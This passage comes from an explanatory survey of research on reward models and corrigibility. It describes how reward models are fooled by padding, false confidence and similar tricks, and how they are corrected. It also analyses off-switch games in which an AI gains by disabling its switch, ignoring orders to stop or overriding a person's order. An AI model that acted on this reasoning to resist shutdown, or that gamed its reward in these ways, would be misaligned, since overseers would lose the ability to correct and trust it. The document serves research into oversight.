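Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) solve part of this problem in *RATE* by rewriting every answer twice. They tested the method on film reviews, measuring whether beginning with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored -7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to -5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the language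 model rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at -5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

As Reber and colleagues added more spelling mistakes, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the other estimates got steadily worse. Their proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that they affect the score separately from the attribute being tested. The first assumption fails if the rewriter lengthens answers to make them more helpful and shortens them to make them less helpful. The change in length then doesn't cancel, and the developer would mistake part of its effect for the effect of helpfulness.

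For widely used reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. One of these models was an attempt to remove several biases, including one towards length, from an earlier model, FsfairX. Double rewriting suggested that the changes had helped less than the averages implied, and might have made the model penalise complex answers.

This method tests an attribute that the developer has already chosen. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose explanations for individual comparisons, then tested each explanation by rewriting both answers. If an explanation is right, adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Passing both tests is stronger evidence than passing one, because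 a rewriter that always tidies up the text would make the first test easier to pass but the second harder.

They used the results to train the explainer further, rewarding explanations that passed both tests. In one example, a reward model had scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v - 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is -1. The higher-scoring answer showed steps and ended with 24, while the other gave only 4. Adding steps to the lower-scoring answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the higher-scoring one lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model scored answers higher for showing steps, even when the steps were wrong.

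At best, 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for explanations that GPT-4o wrote for the same reward model. The tests check only the direction of the change in score, so a feature that changes the score by a tenth of a point can pass as easily as one that changes it by five points.

### Looking inside the reward model

A developer with access to the network can examine its internal activity as well as its scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for doing this. The final score is a weighted sum of numbers inside the network, and each layer adds something to those numbers, so the software can divide the score exactly into contributions from 64 components, two for each of the network's 32 layers.

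Dividing the score exactly among components still doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed. Nadaf tested this by replacing each component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one. In one pair of answers, a component in the last layer contributed the most to the score, 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the corresponding component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Other parts of the network can compensate for a late change, whereas every later layer depends on the first.

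Across three such pairs, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged -0.26 for the reward model Skywork and -0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a developer can't assume the component with the largest contribution is the one to edit.

Labels for what a network represents internally can also be misleading. Nadaf looked for directions in the network's activity that represent concepts such as confidence and hedging. Moving the activity along the confidence direction or the hedging direction raised Skywork's score by a similar amount. Since confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, both directions may also represent something else, such as fluent writing.

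A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for concepts without naming them first. It is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature's effect on the score is roughly its strength times its weight, so a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3 add about 0.6. Nadaf's software includes the method, but Nadaf had not yet tested how much of the score a few features can explain. Researchers would still have to name each feature from examples and replace its activity to check what it does.

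### Deciding which effects are mistakes

He and colleagues applied their explainer to 50 comparisons and identified six ways to raise a reward model's score without improving the answer: padding, polishing the wording, repeating the user's details, adding side topics, sounding decisive, and stating uncertainty in precise-looking terms. A language model helped filter the candidates and the researchers checked its work, but they did not consult the people whose preferences the reward model was supposed to represent.

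The last item shows why that matters. In the example, a user says that a system's accuracy should be around 70%, give or take 2 points. The altered answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in this estimate, a figure with no basis in the question. People would probably object to an invented figure but welcome a calculated one. A developer who penalised every statement of uncertainty would discourage both.

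People may also disagree about whether a factor should count. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups in PRISM who came from different regions and liked different language models. The principles for the first group favoured concise answers, while those for the second often asked for more detail. This finding is tentative because they had only 30 choices from the first group and 80 from the second, and set none aside for testing. If the difference is real, no single weight for length would suit both groups.

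### Changing the reward model

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit a reward model without retraining it. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one answer is sound and the other looks similar but has a fault. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, a language model added the faults, and law students checked the results. The two answers in these pairs are almost equally long on average, so a reward model can't succeed by preferring shorter ones. In pairs where the fault was the removal of necessary caveats, a reward model called GRM scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time.

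To correct such a fault, Liu and colleagues take the pairs that fool the reward model and calculate the average difference in the network's activity between the faulty answers and the sound ones. This gives a direction v. If w stands for the weights that turn the activity into a score, the edit is

new w = w - a × (w · v) × v

Here w · v measures how much the score rises along that direction, and a sets the strength of the edit. Suppose w is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then w · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and with a = 1 the new weights are (0.8, -0.6). Moving along v no longer changes the score, because 0.8 × 0.6 - 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Liu and colleagues combined several directions and used strengths from 1.1 to 2.5, so the reward model penalises the pattern instead of ignoring it.

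Across eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21 percentage points. Accuracy on the other faults rose for five models and fell for three, by up to 1.9 points. Side effects were larger on a separate benchmark, where GRM's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on maths.

Liu and colleagues also tried removing only a direction for style, which they found by comparing long and short answers that were both sound. This lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points on average, and by 15 points for one model. Removing the full directions in the same experiment raised accuracy by 17 points. A developer who blamed "style" and removed only that would usually have gained little, much like the one who set the length weight to zero. The full directions work better but don't correspond to a named trait, so a person can remove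 them without knowing everything the edit affects and has to test for side effects.

He and colleagues corrected reward models by retraining them. They kept the answers that people had preferred and rewrote each rejected answer to include one of the six tricks, so that the reward model would learn not to score answers higher for using it. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary preferences. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench.

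| Reward model | Before | With ordinary preferences | With targeted rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary preferences alone produced at least 60% of the improvement for each model. Without this comparison, He and colleagues might have credited the whole improvement to their explanations. The targeted rewrites mattered more on a second benchmark of biases, accounting for most of the improvement in two of the three models.

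A developer could also correct a written constitution and have a language model use it to label new comparisons, but a correction that one model follows may have little effect on another. Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices in AlpacaEval and extracted principles from the reversed data. With these principles, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% to 66%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

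### Does the correction change the trained AI?

These results concern reward models and labels, and don't show how a language model would behave after training on a corrected reward model. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained with it, and Nadaf says the same question remains open for edits to the reward model. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model on their edited reward models.

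Higher accuracy on a fixed set of pairs might not carry over to training, because training pushes a language model toward answers with high scores. Suppose an edited reward model ranks 99 out of 100 pairs correctly but gives a very high score to answers that repeat the question three times. This flaw would appear as only one error in 100 on a test, but a language model trained with that reward model could learn to repeat the question three times in every answer.

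*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment that does include the training step. The researchers trained a small language model on preferences derived from mixtures of ArmoRM's attributes, then evaluated it on 128 prompts. But they also used ArmoRM to score the results, so if ArmoRM's honesty score still rose with length, a language model that had only become wordier would appear more honest.

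In a better test, the developer would train two copies of a language model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. People who didn't know which copy was which would then compare the copies' answers, and the developer would check correctness and length directly. If the second copy gave shorter answers that were just as correct, the edit would have worked. If the second copy replaced padding with confident language, the developer would have to find and correct that too.

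Even this would show only that a particular correction worked. None of these studies compared people who had the explanations with people who didn't, so they don't show whether explanations improve human oversight. To test that, researchers could plant faults in several reward models and give two groups the same amount of time to correct them. One group would see example answers and total scores, and the other would also see explanations. The researchers would then use each group's corrected reward models to train language models, and have other people judge the answers. Some of the reward models should have no planted fault, because a convincing explanation might lead people to remove something the reward model had got right.

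## Does uncertainty about human values make an AI accept correction?

People can correct a reward model and retrain the AI only if the AI lets them. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off first, so it gains by disabling the switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change it.

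Russell and others proposed making the AI unsure of what people want. If it knows it may have misunderstood them, someone reaching for the off switch gives it useful information.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the reward given by the human's reward function, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share the reward, both gain when she helps the robot learn her reward function.

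Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains about 4 on the robot's.

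The robot therefore needs a different model of a person's behaviour when she is teaching it. A robot that assumes she chooses as though she were alone would conclude from her choosing one of each that she values them exactly equally. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, robots did better after demonstrations chosen to teach them than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. The teachers were programs, so these tests don't show how well people would teach.

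Finding the best pair of policies also takes a lot of computation. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient methods for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. Over time, these methods earn at least about 63% of the best pair's reward, and the researchers prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

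### When to let the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. The AI is considering an action and can do one of three things. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

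If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 - 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The same calculation shows that, for any probability p of at least 0.5 that the action is good, the AI should defer if e is below 1 - p, meaning that she is less likely to be wrong than it is. The table shows what happens when she errs 10% of the time.

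| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by deferring to a human who always judges correctly, and that it gains if it thinks an action it is considering could be either good or bad. An AI that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to defer if the human ever makes mistakes. People would sometimes want an AI not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

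However, the AI acts on its estimate of e, which may be wrong. If she errs 10% of the time but the AI thinks she errs 45% of the time, it values deferring at 1.5, less than the 2 it expects from acting, so it acts at once. She then gets 2 on average instead of 5, because the action is harmful 40% of the time and she would have stopped it in nine out of ten of those cases. If an overseer can inspect the AI's model, they can compare the 45% with a record of how often she has regretted her decisions.

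The noisily rational model makes her error rate e depend on the stakes. With b = 0.2, she errs 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or -10, but 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or -1. If the action is again good with probability 0.6, the AI should defer to her when the stakes are high and act alone when they are low. This policy would be a mistake if, like many people, she judges familiar small matters better than unfamiliar large ones.

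Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 but they make the AI use 0.6, it will always ask, and she will get 8.5 instead of 9. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that making it more willing to defer reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, asking also doesn't reduce her payoff. If each question lowered her payoff by more than 4, the AI in the original example would act alone even if she never made a mistake.

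*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about an AI that is certain of people's preferences, and warns against building AIs on models that ignore uncertainty. Ordinary reward models ignore it because they give each answer a single score.

### When the AI has left something out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives orders from a person and decides whether to follow them. If the AI's model of her is correct, acting on the preferences it infers serves her at least as well as always obeying, and better if she sometimes gives poor orders. But it does better only by disobeying her, which is risky if its model is wrong.

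Suppose a grocery AI scores three cakes for cheapness and taste. The first scores -1 on both, the second 0 and the third 1. A woman orders the second because it is the only one without nuts, but the AI has no feature for nuts. Whatever weights it gives to cheapness and taste, the second cake's total is 0 and the other two totals are equal and opposite, so one of the other cakes scores highest unless all three tie. The AI will treat her order as a mistake and bring a cake with nuts, even if she repeats the order.

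Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. An AI with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than an AI that followed every order. An AI with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct features, but eventually did as well as possible. They therefore recommend giving the AI too many features rather than too few.

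If the features have names, the woman can read the list and notice that nuts are missing. A neural network with hundreds of unnamed features might include one that responds to nuts, but she would have to test the network to find out.

She may not think of every feature missing from the AI's model, so Milli and colleagues also suggest that the AI check whether the model fits her. In their test, the AI obeys her first ten orders. For each one, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have carried out the order if she had those preferences. With the right features, it almost always would have, because an order is usually the best choice under some set of weights on those features. If it often wouldn't have, something is probably missing from the model, so the AI keeps obeying. The order for the nut-free cake fails this test because no weights make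 that cake the best choice.

In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing. If a real person ordered the second cake by mistake, the test might wrongly detect a missing feature, but that would only make the AI more obedient.

### Faults that the AI cannot detect

A test that the AI runs on itself can give the wrong result if the AI has the wrong concepts. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an AI records a good action and a bad one as the same action. Suppose an AI records both "stop" and "carry on" as "carry on". It will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, so it will pass the test and then ignore every order to stop. An overseer who could read the AI's list of actions might notice that "stop" is missing.

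Carey also shows that an AI can be uncertain about a person's values and still ignore her orders. In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or -50 to her, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The AI would normally use her orders to work out which value is correct. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, which makes the AI read -50 as 54. In that case, the AI thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it prefers that action whatever she orders.

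The action is worth -50 and the AI is faulty in 5% of cases, so these faults lower the average result by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, because stopping isn't the best option under any of its hypotheses.

Forcing the AI to stop on command does help. The human can order the safe action and switch the AI off if it does anything else, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Designers could offer the AI a large reward for stopping, but then a working AI would also stop to collect it. They could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the AI would have expected to get by carrying on. Carey shows that the AI then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it yields slightly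 less reward than doing nothing about it, but avoids the switch if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

Carey chose the 10% figure as an illustration, not as an estimate of how often programmers make such errors. In an inspectable model, someone could find this error by checking the AI's estimate of the worst outcome's value.

### Uncertainty that runs out

Even an AI without such faults may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that the AI can instead disable the switch, study people until it knows what they want, and then act.

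In the earlier example, deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. If the AI could find out for certain whether the action is good, it would act only when it should, which is worth 6. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about her preferences.

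If the AI's conclusions were right, this would do no harm, and she would be better off by 1. But people want an off switch in case the AI's conclusions are wrong. Suppose its behavioural model treats all temptation as preference. As it studies the dieter, it will become more confident that she wants cake, and it will expect to serve her better by ignoring her objections. Arbital argues that designers need an AI to accept correction because they don't know how to make it reach the right conclusions from the evidence, and that if they did know, they could let it learn.

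Deferring is useful to the AI only because people's decisions contain information about what they want. If designers made the AI believe that it could never find out what people want, they would remove its reason to defer. For example, if the person's decisions were no better than a coin toss, e would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth 1, while acting at once would be worth 2. The AI would then treat the average of its hypotheses as a fixed goal.

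*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that some people may have no single utility function for the AI to discover. A woman choosing between a free country and a secure one might find neither better. An AI that is unsure only about how much weight she gives freedom will assume there is a right answer, and may eventually choose for her.

If an overseer can inspect the AI's hypotheses, they can see which ones are losing probability and notice that none includes temptation. According to Arbital, however, an AI would have the same reason to resist a change to its hypotheses as a change to a fixed goal. The overseer would need to make the change before the AI could prevent it.

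### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or new version of the operating system, and the AI knows which version its code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

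| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks for permission but can't tell her which code it has, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth -1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average result is (-1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI can do better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which gives (3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore runs code without asking her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake and she and the AI have the same goal.

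Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies if the human knows everything the AI knows. But giving her only some of the information she lacks can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI should always ask if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but it should run one kind of code without asking if she can see the full version number.

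A full explanation solves the problem in this example. If the AI can tell her which code it has, she can make the right decision in all four cases. The average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the AI has no reason to bypass her. An inspectable model could also help by showing her why the AI proposes an action. But with a more complex task, she might have time for only part of the explanation, and Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI send slightly more information can make it defer less.

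These results come from games with one decision and known payoffs. They show that an AI with the right goals can have reasons to avoid shutdown, but not how often real AIs would have such reasons.

### Requiring the AI to accept correction

Because uncertainty about human values can fail in many ways to make an AI accept correction, some researchers want an AI to accept it whatever the AI has learned about those values. Carey suggests a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the AI. The module's code would be short enough for programmers to check thoroughly. Even if its reward function was wrong, the AI would also need to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

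Later proposals change the AI's goals or preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to serve a human's utility function, and that nobody knows how to ensure this. It presents a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates to that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an AI has no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. Such an AI could be certain of its goal and still have no reason to prevent a shutdown.

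*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI separate utilities for safety and for its task. It proves an upper limit on how often such an AI would break the safety requirements. The limit rises in proportion to the errors in the AI's learned utilities and in its control of its actions, and falls if designers set wider safety margins. Separating safety from the task therefore reduces the harm from a wrong model of people's values, but the AI still has to learn the safety utilities accurately.

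A separate requirement to accept correction is also easier to test, because the overseer doesn't need to know whether the AI has learned the right values. The overseer can give the AI a task it strongly prefers to finish and tell it to stop halfway. If it stops, that is some evidence that the requirement works, although an AI that recognised the test might behave differently at other times.

Designers also have to decide when the requirement should apply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different behaviour in different situations. The car taking the toddler to preschool should ignore the child but obey her mother, and if her mother tells it to stop on a motorway, it should pull over first. To follow these rules, the car has to work out who is speaking, what she means and where it is safe to stop. It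 could get any of these wrong, even if it accepts every correction it recognises.
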